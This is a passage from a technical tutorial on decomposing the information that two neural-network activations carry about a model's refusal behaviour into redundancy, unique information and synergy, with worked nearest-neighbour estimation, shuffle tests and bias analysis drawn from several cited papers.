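The next table applies these definitions to three models. Each cell gives redundancy, the unique information of each activation, and synergy, in that order and in bits. The middle column covers the earlier model in which A singles out refusals and B singles out clarifying questions. *On the Structure of Information* (Gottwald and Braun, 2024) presents the same system as the four-answer example with one answer removed, and its values match the first four rows. The last row uses Allison Goodwell and Praveen Kumar's measure, which rescales minimum mutual information according to how strongly the sources are correlated. For the refusal example, shared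 exclusions uses only the activations' signs.

| Definition | Four drinks | Refuse, comply or ask | Refuse only if both are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 1 / 0 / 1 | 0.585 / 0.333 / 0.333 | 0.311 / 0 / 0.500 |
| Minimum mutual information | 1 / 0 / 1 | 0.918 / 0 / 0.667 | 0.311 / 0 / 0.500 |
| BROJA | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0.252 / 0.667 / 0 | 0.311 / 0 / 0.500 |
| Blackwell order (Kolchinsky) | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 0.918 / 0 | 0.311 / 0 / 0.500 |
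| Shared exclusions | 0.415 / 0.585 / 0.415 | 0.390 / 0.528 / 0.138 | 0.123 / 0.189 / 0.311 |
| Rescaled redundancy | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0.434 / 0.484 / 0.183 | 0 / 0.311 / 0.189 |

In the middle column, the Blackwell values add up to 1.837 bits, more than the 1.585 bits that the two activations carry together.

The first four definitions disagree about the drinks but give the same split for refusal, because A and B have the same statistical relationship with refusal and so are equally useful in any decision. The definitions still agree if B is positive on 80% of prompts, because we could then imitate B by adding noise to A. But they can disagree for other behaviours with two outcomes, as they do when one activation reveals the outcome with certainty on 27.8% of prompts and the other indicates the correct outcome on 80%.

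Oddly, redundancy can increase under BROJA when the model's behaviour is described in less detail. The refusal example is a coarser version of the drinks example, because recording only whether the model picks hot tea gives the same probabilities as refusal. Under BROJA, A and B have no redundancy about which of the four drinks the model picks, but 0.311 bits about whether it picks hot tea. Liardi and colleagues prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. If a measure never gives negative redundancy, satisfies independent identity and never loses redundancy when the target becomes more detailed, then independent sources cannot have redundancy about any function of the two. I_min avoids the anomaly in this example, but has the same fault in others.

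Some conclusions about the refusal example do not depend on the definition. Synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits in every row. If no part may be negative, redundancy can be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits, and synergy anything from 0.189 to 0.5 bits. The two activations therefore have some synergistic information about refusal under every such definition. But whether most of the information is synergistic depends on the definition, since the synergistic share ranges from 23% to 62%, and so does whether either activation has unique information.

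Liardi and colleagues suggest choosing a measure by first asking what independent sources should provide. If a researcher wants to know whether two activations track different features of an answer, I_min and minimum mutual information are poor choices, and BROJA is the natural one for two sources. If the parts are supposed to be amounts of usable information, shared exclusions has a serious defect because it can produce negative values. Sampling error also matters, because Kolchinsky's redundancy can jump after a tiny change in the probabilities, whereas I_min, BROJA and shared exclusions change continuously.

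A researcher should choose the definition of redundancy before seeing the results, and name it in the report. The report should also give the three mutual informations and the range of synergy possible when all parts are non-negative, so that readers can see how much of a result depends on the definition. A researcher who uses I_min should also calculate BROJA if the behaviour has more than two outcomes or the activations are reliable in different cases. If the two measures give different redundancies, I_min alone can't support the claim that two activations carry the same information.

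## Estimating the split from nearest neighbours

The calculations so far started from known probabilities. A researcher studying a real model has only a table of prompts, with two activations and a behaviour in each row, and no formula for an activation's density among refusals. They could sort each activation into bins and count the prompts. For the model that refuses only when A and B are both positive, two bins per activation, split at zero, would be perfect, but usually we don't know where to split.

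*Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* (Ross, 2014) shows how strongly the estimate depends on bin size. If every bin holds a single sample, the estimate equals the full entropy of the behaviour, even for an irrelevant activation, because each bin contains only one outcome. If one bin holds every sample, the estimate is zero. The right size is somewhere in between, but Ross found no way to work it out from simple statistics of the data. For two artificial data sets of 10,000 samples with the same mix of outcomes, the best bins held about 100 samples in one and about 600 in the other. Ross's alternative, which uses distances between samples, worked well on both with any low setting of its one parameter.

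Barà and colleagues based their decomposition on the same idea in *Partial information decomposition for discrete target and continuous source random variables* (2025). They released it as a free MATLAB toolbox.

### From distances to information

The estimate uses a box around one refused prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 5. The box is small where prompts are dense. *The topology of synergy* explains that the longer the distance to that neighbour, the lower the probability in that region.

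Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004), made this exact. Let P be the probability that a new sample would land in the box. With N samples, a natural guess is that P is about k/N. But the data determine the size of the box, so P varies, and the average of its natural logarithm is not ln(k/N) but

ψ(k) − ψ(N).

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. For whole numbers it is

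ψ(n) = −0.577 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1).

For example, with k = 2 and N = 8, ln(2/8) is −1.386, while ψ(2) − ψ(8) is −1.593. The result holds for any continuous distribution in any number of dimensions.

Specific information about refusal is the average log ratio between two densities, one among refusals and one among all prompts. A density is roughly a probability divided by a volume, so if we use the same box for both, the volume cancels and only the two probabilities matter. Suppose the box reaches the k-th nearest refusal, out of N_i refusals in total. The log probability among refusals is then about ψ(k) − ψ(N_i). If m prompts of any kind lie strictly inside the box, the box reaches the (m + 1)-th neighbour overall, so the log probability among all prompts is about ψ(m + 1) − ψ(N). Subtracting gives

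ψ(N) − ψ(N_i) + ψ(k) − ψ(m + 1).

This is one prompt's contribution to Ross's estimator. In Ross's illustration, the third-nearest sample with the same label is the sixth-nearest overall, so k is 3 and m + 1 is 6.

Kraskov and colleagues designed their estimator for two continuous variables. For each sample, it adds ψ(N) and ψ(k), then subtracts one digamma term for each variable, based on how many samples are close in that variable alone. If we set the distance between two prompts to zero when their labels match and to infinity when they differ, their formula becomes Ross's.

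### The algorithm for two activations

To decompose the information from A and B, Barà and colleagues need the specific information from the pair and from each activation separately. They use the following procedure for each outcome i.

1. Take a prompt with outcome i and treat it as a point with coordinates A and B.
2. Find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among prompts with the same outcome. The distance between two prompts is the larger of their difference in A and their difference in B, so the box is a square.
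3. Count all prompts closer than this distance, whatever their outcome. Call this count m_AB.
4. Keep the distance, but look only at A. Count the prompts whose A value is closer than this distance, first among all prompts (m_A) and then among those with outcome i (m_A,i). Do the same for B.
5. Put the counts into digamma functions and average over all prompts with outcome i.

None of the counts includes the prompt itself. The two formulas are

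Î(T=i; A,B) = ψ(N) − ψ(N_i) + ψ(k) − (1/N_i) Σ ψ(m_AB + 1)

Î(T=i; A) = ψ(N) − ψ(N_i) + (1/N_i) Σ [ψ(m_A,i + 1) − ψ(m_A + 1)],

where the sums run over the N_i prompts with outcome i. The formula for B is the same as for A. The results are in nats, and multiplying by 1.443 converts them to bits.

We repeat this for every outcome, then apply I_min to the single-activation values, weighting each outcome by N_i/N. We use the same weights to compute the three mutual informations, and get the other parts by subtraction as before.

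The three mutual informations don't depend on I_min, so the same run also gives minimum mutual information and the range of synergy possible when no part is negative. It doesn't give BROJA or shared exclusions, but *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) develops a separate nearest-neighbour estimator for shared exclusions.

Barà and colleagues define d_i as the distance to the k-th neighbour, but then count samples within d_i/2. Code based on these formulas only works if d_i is twice that distance, which is the convention Kraskov and colleagues use.

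The scale of the activations matters too. Multiplying A by 100 leaves every true mutual information unchanged, but distances in the joint space would then depend almost entirely on A. *An Approach to Decompose the Information Shared* (Barà, Antonacci and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on heartbeat and breathing, rescaled each source to zero mean and unit variance first.

Tied activations cause a more serious problem. Many artificial neurons output exactly zero whenever their input is negative. Suppose A and B are both zero on more than k refused prompts. For each of these prompts, the distance to the k-th neighbour is zero and no prompt is strictly closer, so m_AB is 0. With 300 prompts, half of them refused, and k = 5, each prompt in the group contributes 2.78 nats, or about 4 bits, to the estimated information about a behaviour with only 1 bit of entropy. Adding a tiny amount of random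 noise to break the ties avoids this. The underlying difficulty, as *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* explains, is that when a variable is partly discrete and partly continuous, its mutual information with another variable is well defined, but the separate entropies that most estimators combine are not.

### Why every count uses the same distance

We could instead search for a new k-th neighbour in A alone. That neighbour would be much nearer, because two prompts are more likely to be close in A than in both A and B. For the model that refuses only when both activations are positive, with 300 prompts and k = 5, the box around a typical refusal is about 0.13 wide in the joint space but would be only about 0.03 wide in A alone.

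The width matters because the derivation treats the density as constant throughout the box, which Kraskov and colleagues identify as its only approximation for the entropy of a single variable. A wide box blurs more detail than a narrow one, so using different widths would give the joint estimate and the single-activation estimates errors of different sizes. Synergy is calculated by subtracting these estimates, so it would include the difference between their errors. Reusing the joint distance blurs all the estimates by the same amount, and much of the error cancels. Ross uses the same neighbour for both densities for this reason, and notes that the cancellation is only partial.

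Reusing the distance introduces another, smaller approximation. The k-th neighbour lies on the edge of the box in only one coordinate. If that coordinate is A, the distance is exact for the digamma term that uses the count of refusals in A. In B, the next refusal beyond those counted is slightly further away than the formula assumes. Kraskov and colleagues accept this error because it vanishes as the counts grow.

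### One refused prompt, step by step

Suppose the model refused 8 of 16 prompts, and we set k to 2. The counts below come from an illustration by Barà and colleagues. We draw a box around one refused prompt, just large enough to reach the second-nearest refusal. Three prompts lie strictly inside it: the nearest refusal and two compliances. Six prompts are within the same distance in A alone, including three refusals, and seven are within it in B alone, including four refusals.

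Every term starts with ψ(16) − ψ(8), which is 1/8 + 1/9 + … + 1/15 = 0.725. The rest depends on the counts.

| | Same outcome | All prompts | Calculation | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | k = 2 | 3 | 0.725 + ψ(2) − ψ(4) = 0.725 − (1/2 + 1/3) | −0.108 |
| A alone | 3 | 6 | 0.725 + ψ(4) − ψ(7) = 0.725 − (1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) | 0.109 |
| B alone | 4 | 7 | 0.725 + ψ(5) − ψ(8) = 0.725 − (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7) | 0.216 |

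Plain proportions give similar values. If we include the neighbour on the edge, the box contains 2 of the 8 refusals and 4 of the 16 prompts. Refusals are as common in the box as elsewhere, so the log ratio is 0. For B, the proportions are 5 of 8 and 8 of 16, which gives ln 1.25 = 0.223. The digamma function shifts these values slightly so that they are correct on average.

Only the average over prompts is meaningful. The joint value for this prompt, −0.108, cannot be the information that A and B provide about refusal, because specific information is never negative and the pair can't provide less than B does alone. Using it to calculate synergy would give −0.108 − 0.216 = −0.324 nats.

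A negative term can be correct, because the density among refusals is lower than the overall density at some points, just as a positive A is evidence against compliance even on prompts where the model complies. But with such small counts, a single term is mostly noise. If one of the two compliances had fallen just outside the box, the joint term would have been 0.225 instead of −0.108. Averaging over many refusals reduces this noise, though eight would still be far too few.

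We must also average A's and B's terms separately over the prompts before taking the minimum. If we instead took the smaller term for each prompt, noise would make A's term smaller on some prompts and B's on others, and the average of these minimums would be too low.

### Gates with known answers

Barà and colleagues tested the estimator on the two models from the earlier examples, one positive only when both inputs are positive and the other positive when their signs agree. The inputs, A and B, were uniform and independent. A was positive half the time, while B was positive between 5% and 95% of the time, depending on the setting. For each setting, they generated 100 data sets of 300 samples and used k = 5.

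On average, the estimates followed the theoretical values of all four parts. For sign agreement, they reproduced the shift from synergy to information unique to A as B became mostly positive or mostly negative. When a positive output required two positive inputs, the total information rose with B's share of positive values, and the unique information switched from B to A as that share passed 50%. Below 50%, B is positive less often than A, so it more often prevents a positive output.

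The largest errors were in the joint information and the synergy. For sign agreement, Barà and colleagues report that both came out too low.

These gates are a fairly easy test. The estimator assumes constant density, which holds here except at the thresholds and the outer edges. Each source is a single number, the sources are independent, and the labels contain no noise. The results show that 300 samples can be enough to recover the split under these conditions, but activations in a trained network can violate all of them.

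Even here, Barà and colleagues found that the estimate was not always possible when an outcome was rare. With k = 5, an outcome must occur at least six times before any sample has a fifth neighbour with the same label. If B is positive on 5% of prompts, a model that refuses only when both activations are positive will refuse 2.5% of the time. That is an average of 7.5 refusals in 300 prompts, and about a quarter of data sets would contain fewer than six. One correction Barà and colleagues suggest is to treat a very unlikely outcome as if its entropy were zero. This mimics a target that never changes, so it would not help someone studying rare refusals.

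Their first application to real data used breathing as the target, with two outcomes, inhaling or exhaling. The sources were pairs of consecutive heartbeat intervals and pairs of consecutive blood pressure readings from 61 people, with 300 observations each. When the subjects were tilted from lying flat to 45 degrees, the information unique to heartbeat fell and the information unique to blood pressure rose, while redundancy and synergy did not change significantly. These results match known physiology, but nobody knows the true values, so this application tests the estimator less strictly than the gates do.

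A later application comes closer to the problem of activations and behaviour, because its target is the state of a whole network and its sources are pairs of units. In *Redundant and synergistic interactions in a complex network*, Barà, Antonacci and colleagues (2025) studied 59 simulated chaotic oscillators, 59 electronic ones, and 68 brain areas in 21 people. For the oscillators, the target was one of 36 combinations of coupling strength and a setting that controls how chaotic the units are. For the brain, it was whether the person's eyes were open or closed. Every simulated oscillator had more synergy than redundancy when averaged over its partners, as did 39 of the 59 electronic ones. Redundancy was larger overall in the brain recordings, but some of it may be an artefact, because reconstructing brain activity from scalp recordings can mix one area's signal into another's.

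### The shuffle test

An estimate can be positive even when neither activation is related to the outcome. For each outcome, I_min counts the difference between the two activations' estimates as unique information in the activation with the larger estimate. Two irrelevant activations will almost never have exactly equal estimates, so one of them will appear to have unique information.

Barà and colleagues therefore compare each estimate with the values chance would produce. They randomly shuffle the target labels, recalculate every part, and repeat this many times (1,000 in the gate simulations). Each shuffle preserves the number of refusals and the relationship between A and B, but breaks any link between the activations and the behaviour.

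If the labels are random, ψ(k) − ψ(N_i) and ψ(m + 1) − ψ(N) have the same average, because both estimate the log probability of the same box. The estimate of the joint information therefore averages exactly zero over all possible orderings. Kraskov and colleagues found the same behaviour numerically for two independent continuous variables, but had no proof.

Each part is tested separately for each outcome. With two outcomes and four parts, there are eight comparisons. If these were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 34%. Barà and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so an estimate should exceed 99.375% of the shuffled values to pass. A part counts as significant if it passes for at least one outcome.

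The printed formula sets the threshold at percentile 100 − 0.05/(Q·m), where Q is the number of outcomes and m the number of parts. This mixes a percentage with a fraction, so for Q·m = 8 it gives 99.994 instead of 99.375. With 1,000 shuffles, a measured value effectively has to exceed every shuffled value to pass the printed threshold.

Fifty shuffles cannot support a threshold stricter than about 2%, because an irrelevant activation has a 1 in 51 chance of beating them all. The corrected threshold needs at least 159 shuffles for two outcomes and 2,879 for the 36 outcomes in the 2025 oscillator study, where Barà and colleagues used 50. Under the rule that one significant outcome is enough, a part with no real information would pass about half the time if the outcomes were independent. The study's average significance rates of 97% to 100% are well above that, but they should be compared with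 a baseline of about 50% rather than 5%.

Comparing the estimate with shuffles also requires the prompts to be interchangeable. If a data set contains 20 paraphrases of each request, the paraphrases will probably have similar activations and the same label, so each prompt's nearest neighbours will be its own paraphrases. The estimate will then look far better than any estimate from shuffled labels, even if the activations would be little help in predicting the label of a new request. Shuffling the labels of whole groups of paraphrases would be a fairer comparison. Consecutive samples of a brain recording have the same problem.

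Even a well-run shuffle test can't establish that A and B are synergistic. Shuffling removes every relationship between the activations and the behaviour, so a significant result for synergy rules out only that the behaviour is unrelated to both A and B. Suppose refusal depends on A alone. The true synergy is zero, but the estimate is the information from the pair minus the information from A. Both values are large, and their errors may not cancel. In the shuffled data both values are close to zero, so the shuffles don't show how large the remaining error can be.

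The gate simulations show some evidence of this problem. When the output depended on whether the inputs had the same sign, the test found significant redundancy too often, even though the true redundancy was zero. Barà and colleagues relate this to the variance of the estimates. Shuffling probably understates that variance, because samples with the same outcome cluster together in the real data, so the boxes are smaller and the counts noisier than in the shuffled data.

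A researcher could address the question more directly by shuffling B's values only among prompts with the same outcome. Each activation keeps its own relationship with the behaviour, so the true redundancy stays the same and only the joint information can change. For sign agreement, this shuffle reduces the true synergy from 1 bit to 0. For the model that refuses only when both activations are positive, it reduces synergy from 0.5 bits to 0.23, because two separate clues still identify refusals better together than either does alone. If the original estimate clearly exceeds the estimates from the shuffled data, the way A and B occur together carries information about the behaviour beyond what two separate clues would provide.

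## How estimation errors distort the four parts

A shuffle test shows what values chance can produce, but not how much real information an estimate has missed. Missed information also affects the four parts unequally, because three of them are calculated by subtraction.

In the simplest case, activation A provides at least as much information as B about every outcome. Redundancy is then I(B;T), A's unique information is I(A;T) − I(B;T), and synergy is I(A,B;T) − I(A;T). An error in I(A,B;T) changes only synergy. An error in I(A;T) moves bits between A's unique information and synergy, and an error in I(B;T) moves bits between redundancy and A's unique information.

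### Boxes that are too wide

The nearest-neighbour estimator draws a box around each refused prompt and compares the refusal rate inside the box with the overall rate. Suppose 75 of 300 prompts are refused and k is 5. If the box contains only refusals, four of them lie strictly inside it, and the prompt contributes ψ(300) − ψ(75), or about 2 bits, which is the full surprisal of a refusal.

Now suppose the box is so wide that refusals are no more common inside it than outside. To include k refusals, it has to hold about kN/N_i prompts, which is 20 here. Replacing the digamma functions with logarithms, the contribution is

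ln(N/N_i) + ln k − ln(kN/N_i) = 0.

The estimate is zero even if the activations determine the behaviour completely. Kraskov and colleagues attribute most of their estimator's bias to this kind of blurring.

Extra dimensions widen the box quickly. For the model that refuses exactly when the signs of A and B agree, with both activations uniform over a range of 1, 300 prompts give a box about 0.13 wide around a typical refusal. That is narrow enough to stay mostly on one side of zero. If we add eight irrelevant coordinates with the same range, keeping the box that narrow would take 5 × 60⁵ prompts, or about 3.9 billion. With only 300, the box must be at least about two thirds as wide as the full range, so for most prompts it extends past zero and includes compliances as well as refusals.

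Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, give a general argument that if the data span a range A in each of K dimensions and the finest detail has size a, we need far more than (A/a)^K samples. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, proved that for two continuous variables with d dimensions in total, the bias with N samples shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/d), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this upper bound takes about four times as many samples in two dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in ten, though the bias on a particular data set may be much smaller than the bound.

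In small simulated gates, Barà and colleagues found that the bias of the joint information grew, as expected, when they reduced the number of samples or raised k. Adding a third source to the AND gate also increased the percentage bias considerably. The standard deviation fell with more samples but hardly changed with k, although Ross says a larger k generally reduces sampling error.

Abdelaleem and colleagues ran a much harder test, passing ten hidden variables through random neural networks to produce two 500-dimensional vectors that share 4 bits. The Kraskov estimator gave between 1 and 2.8 bits, depending on k and the sample size, and did not converge on 4 even with 16,384 samples. So an estimator that measures distances in all 500 dimensions can fail even when the relevant structure has few. The task was feasible, since their own neural estimator gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits with 256 samples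 and 3.7 ± 0.1 with 16,384. Both variables in this test were continuous, so we can't infer from it how many bits an estimate would lose for a behaviour with two outcomes. But the estimator in Barà and colleagues' method measures distances in the same way as the Kraskov estimator.

### One noisy source affects every term

The decomposition uses the distance from the joint space for every source, so adding irrelevant coordinates to B also widens the box in A.

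Suppose the model refuses whenever A is positive, and B is a vector of irrelevant numbers. A has 1 bit of unique information. With 300 prompts and k = 5, the fifth-nearest refusal would be about 0.008 away if the search used A alone. Six or seven irrelevant coordinates in B are enough to raise that distance to about 0.4. If the distance is 0.4 for every prompt, most boxes include many prompts where A has the opposite sign, and the estimate of A's information falls from 1 bit to about 0.61.

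The joint estimate also falls to about 0.61 bits, because the irrelevant coordinates exclude refusals and compliances in equal proportion. Synergy therefore correctly stays at zero. If we had searched in A separately, we would have estimated A's information correctly at 1 bit but calculated a synergy of 0.61 − 1 = −0.39 bits. Using a shared distance avoids this error but understates A's unique information.

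This cancellation does not occur when the information really is synergistic. If the model instead refuses when the sign of A agrees with the sign of one coordinate in B, the single-source values are zero however wide the box is. At the same distance of 0.4, the estimated synergy falls from 1 bit to about 0.37. This is a larger loss than that of unique information in the previous example because the box now has to separate positive from negative values in two coordinates, not one. This effect may explain a finding that wide activations have mostly unique information and little synergy.

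Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, studied estimates that bin each source or assume Gaussian variables. Small samples inflated both synergy and redundancy, but synergy far more. With S outcomes, R bins per source and N samples, the bias of synergy grows as S × R²/N, because the joint table has R² cells for each outcome, while the bias of redundancy grows at most as S × R/N. In one simulation, uncorrected estimates from few samples put synergy above redundancy, although the true redundancy was larger.

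Lorenz and colleagues recommend at least 4 × S × R² samples, even with their corrections, where S is the number of possible behaviours and R is the number of bins per activation. For a model that either refuses or complies, that is 128 prompts with four bins and 512 with eight. One of their corrections shuffles the labels, measures the information that remains, and subtracts it from the original estimate. This wouldn't recover the joint information that a nearest-neighbour estimate misses, because that estimate already averages zero when the labels are random.

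If a binned estimate of synergy is much higher than a nearest-neighbour estimate from the same prompts, the difference may arise because the two estimates are biased in opposite directions. The true synergy could lie between them, but this isn't guaranteed.

### The smaller of two noisy values

Even if the estimates of specific information were correct on average, the redundancy calculated from them would be too low, because the Williams-Beer rule takes the smaller estimate for each outcome. When the true values are equal, sampling noise determines which estimate is smaller, so the rule always takes the one with the more negative error.

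For two independent, normally distributed estimates with the same mean and standard deviation s, the expected minimum is below that mean by

s/√π ≈ 0.564 s.

This follows because the minimum of two values is their average minus half the distance between them. The average is unbiased, so the expected shortfall is half the mean distance between the estimates. Their difference has a standard deviation of s√2, so the mean distance is 2s/√π and the shortfall is s/√π.

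With s = 0.05 bits, the shortfall is 0.028 bits. Redundancy is subtracted in the formulas for unique information and added in the formula for synergy, so the error affects all four parts. For the model that refuses only when both activations are positive, the expected values change as follows.

| Part | True value | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0.311 | 0.283 |
| Unique to A | 0 | 0.028 |
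| Unique to B | 0 | 0.028 |
| Synergy | 0.500 | 0.472 |

The total is still 0.811 bits, so checking that the parts add up will not reveal the problem.

The shortfall shrinks as the true values move further apart. If A's value exceeds B's by 2s, or 0.1 bits here, B's estimate is nearly always the smaller one and the shortfall drops to about 0.0025 bits. A and B are measured on the same prompts, so their errors may be correlated, which also reduces the shortfall. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.020 bits instead of 0.028. Exact copies have identical estimates, so they have no shortfall. The shortfall is therefore largest when two activations are equally informative and their errors are largely independent. In that case, the rule understates their redundancy and assigns unique information to both.

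The number of outcomes matters because the rule takes a separate minimum for each. If the number of prompts stays the same, quadrupling the number of equally likely outcomes leaves a quarter as many prompts for each, which roughly doubles the standard deviation of each estimate and the shortfall. Minimum mutual information averages over outcomes before taking a single minimum, so its shortfall is smaller. Going from two sources to three raises the shortfall from 0.564 s to 0.846 s when all three have equal values.

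Barà and colleagues' three-source AND gate too often showed significant unique information in activations that should have had almost none. Taking the minimum would produce errors in that direction. But because it lowers redundancy, it can't explain why their sign-agreement gate showed significant redundancy too often.

A larger sample reduces the shortfall only slowly, because s is proportional to 1/√N. Another remedy is to split the prompts, using one half to decide which source has the smaller value for each outcome and the other half to estimate that value. If the true values are equal, the bias disappears because either choice is correct. If they differ, an occasional wrong choice makes the redundancy estimate slightly too high. Each estimate also uses only half the prompts, which widens the boxes.

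### Behaviours that occur only a few times

The results can be poor even when an outcome occurs six times, the minimum for k = 5. If a model refused exactly six prompts, the fifth-nearest refusal to any one of them would also be the farthest, so each box would have to stretch across all the refusals and every compliance in between.

In the earlier model that refuses only when A and B are both positive, with B positive on 5% of prompts, the refusals lie in a strip 0.5 long in A but only 0.05 wide in B. If the model refuses 7 of 300 prompts, the fifth-nearest refusal to one in the middle of the strip might be 0.2 away. The box around that middle refusal would then also extend 0.2 in both directions in B, far outside the strip. It would contain only four other refusals and, on average, about 21 compliances.

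Putting the expected counts into the estimator's formulas gives the following values for refusal, in bits.

| Information about refusal | True value | From this box |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B alone | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| A and B together | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Redundancy | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Unique to B | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Synergy | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The error mostly affects B's unique information. The box is too wide to show how closely refusals cluster in B, and this affects B's own estimate and the joint estimate almost equally, so synergy hardly changes. If every refusal had a similar error, the estimate of the total information would be about 0.057 bits too low, which is about a third of the behaviour's entropy of 0.169 bits.

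Rescaling doesn't solve this problem, because A and B already have the same spread across all prompts and differ in how tightly the refusals cluster. Lowering k to 1 would help, since the nearest refusal would be only about 0.04 away and the box would include hardly any compliances. But the estimate would then average seven very noisy terms.

In the gate simulations by Barà and colleagues, when outcomes were unbalanced, estimation failed mainly with small samples or large k, and the percentage bias was higher where it succeeded. If a model refuses 1% of the usual prompts, collecting more of them is an inefficient way to get more refusals. A researcher could include more prompts that lead to refusal, but the result would then describe the new mix of prompts.

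### How units change the answer

Because multiplying an activation by a constant changes which prompts are neighbours, it can have a drastic effect on the four estimated parts.

Suppose we multiply A by 1,000 in the balanced version of the AND example, where each activation is positive half the time. Distances in the joint space are now distances in A, and every box is wide enough to contain the whole range of B. All prompts therefore count as neighbours in B, and B's estimated information is exactly zero. The joint count equals the count in A, so the pair appears to carry only what A carries. The estimate would be about 0.311 bits unique to A and nothing else, or 0.311 bits unique to B if we multiplied B instead, although the correct answer has no unique information.

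For the model that refuses when the signs agree, the same mistake removes the entire bit of synergy. A alone carries no information, so all four parts come out near zero.

Gao, Oh and Viswanath describe an extreme version with a uniform distribution on a rectangle with sides ℓ and 1/ℓ. The area is always 1, so the entropy is always zero. Yet for any sample size, increasing ℓ can make the distances between neighbours, and therefore the estimated entropy, as large as we like. They had to exclude such distributions to prove that the estimator converges at a definite rate.

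Standardising every activation to a variance of 1 keeps the result from depending on an arbitrary choice of units. But when a source is a vector, distances can be misleading with or without standardising. If only one of 500 coordinates is related to refusal, standardising gives each of the other 499 as much influence on the distance as that one. Without standardising, a few coordinates with large values could dominate the distance, even if they are unrelated to refusal.

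This dependence can't be removed completely. Abdelaleem and colleagues note that mutual information doesn't change when we relabel values one-to-one, but that no estimator can behave consistently under every such change. Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars and controlled bias*, point out that the researcher has to choose in advance how to measure distance. They also use the invariance to transform the data into a form that suits the estimator better. For activations, one could replace each value with its rank among all prompts, which preserves the information in each coordinate but stops a few extreme values from setting the scale.

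### The logarithmic ceiling

When both variables are continuous, nearest-neighbour estimators also need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the true mutual information, as Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) showed in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*. The reason is again that the estimators assume density is constant within each box. This assumption fails when one variable almost copies the other, because the data then lie along a line much thinner than the box.

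Kraskov estimates cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k + 1), which is about 5.8 bits for 300 samples and 10.5 bits for 8,000 when k = 5. Each doubling of the sample size raises this maximum by about one bit.

It would be convenient if estimates below the ceiling were reliable, but Gorle and Weissman (2026), in *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation*, show that they are not. They studied a Gaussian variable and a noisy copy of it, reducing the noise as the sample grew. The error depends on the ratio

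u = N e^(−I),

where I is the true information in nats. If u settles at some fixed value, the estimates from different data sets become almost identical, but they agree on a value that is wrong by a fixed amount. Gorle and Weissman derive that amount from u, k and the number of dimensions.

With 8,000 samples, k = 5 and u = 10, the true information is about 9.6 bits, which is 0.86 bits below the ceiling. The average estimate was too low by 0.41 bits in one dimension, 1.05 bits in two and 2.40 bits in four. Counting the boxes that make the largest possible contribution to the estimate would not have revealed the problem in four dimensions, where only 0.03% of boxes did so. The error bars did not reveal it either, because the 95% interval for the average error extended less than 0.01 bits either way.

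This ceiling matters less for a discrete behaviour, because the behaviour's entropy already limits the information. If there are no ties, at least k − 1 prompts lie strictly inside each box, so a prompt with outcome i can contribute at most ψ(N) − ψ(N_i), which is almost exactly the outcome's surprisal. With 300 prompts and 150 refusals, the maximum is 1.002 bits and the behaviour's entropy is 1 bit. The estimate can therefore reach the full entropy even with a modest sample.

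The need for exponentially many prompts returns when there are many outcomes. A choice among 1,000 equally likely words has an entropy of about 10 bits, and with k = 5 we would need at least 6,000 prompts to have six examples of each word. The information can also be hard to estimate when the entropy is low. Suppose refusal switches on and off across 100 narrow bands of A's values, and we have 300 prompts. A determines the behaviour and carries 1 bit about it, but a box that reaches the fifth-nearest refusal would span several bands, so the estimate would be far too low.

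### Checking an estimate at the study's own sample size

The best simple check is whether the estimate changes with the amount of data. Holmes and Nemenman divide the samples at random into two equal groups, then three, and so on up to ten, and estimate the information in each group. If the average drifts by much more than the standard deviation as the groups get smaller, the estimate is probably biased at the full sample size too. They repeat this for several values of k and choose one with no visible drift and the smallest standard deviation. The result should also be similar for nearby values of k.

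The groups must not overlap. Bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the data with replacement, is not a substitute because it creates duplicate points, which the estimator treats as very fine structure. For two Gaussian variables with 0.32 bits of mutual information, Holmes and Nemenman obtained an average of 0.32 bits from independent data sets of 200 samples, but 1.32 bits from bootstrapped copies of one data set.

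For a decomposition, the check needs to cover redundancy, unique information and synergy separately, because the minimum can make them drift even when the three mutual informations are stable. We can also use the groups to estimate s. Holmes and Nemenman find that the variance is proportional to 1/N, so we can measure it in small groups and extrapolate to the full sample, which gives a rough size for the shortfall in redundancy. Rare behaviours limit how far we can divide the data. If only seven of 300 prompts lead to refusals, dividing the prompts into ten groups would leave some groups without any refusals.

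Holmes and Nemenman note that nobody knows how the bias of a nearest-neighbour estimate depends on N, so we can't reliably correct the estimate by extrapolating its drift to an infinite sample. An estimate that doesn't drift can still be wrong. If the boxes are far too wide at every available sample size, the estimate can stay near zero throughout. When Abdelaleem and colleagues applied a similar check to a neural estimator, the results followed a nearly straight line but led to an estimate of 3.51 bits instead of the true 4.

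Repeating the analysis on different scales, such as standardised values and ranks, is also a useful check. Both describe the same activations, so a large change in the split between the four parts is an estimation error.

Another check is to randomly shuffle B's values across prompts, which preserves B's dimension and distribution but breaks its connection with both A and the behaviour. True redundancy and synergy are then zero, and all the information is unique to A. We can compare the estimate of A's information in this decomposition with an estimate from A alone, using A's own neighbours. If the estimate from A alone is much larger, B's dimensions are making the boxes too wide for A.

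None of these checks shows whether the estimator would find synergy if it were there. For that, we can plant some in the study's own activations:

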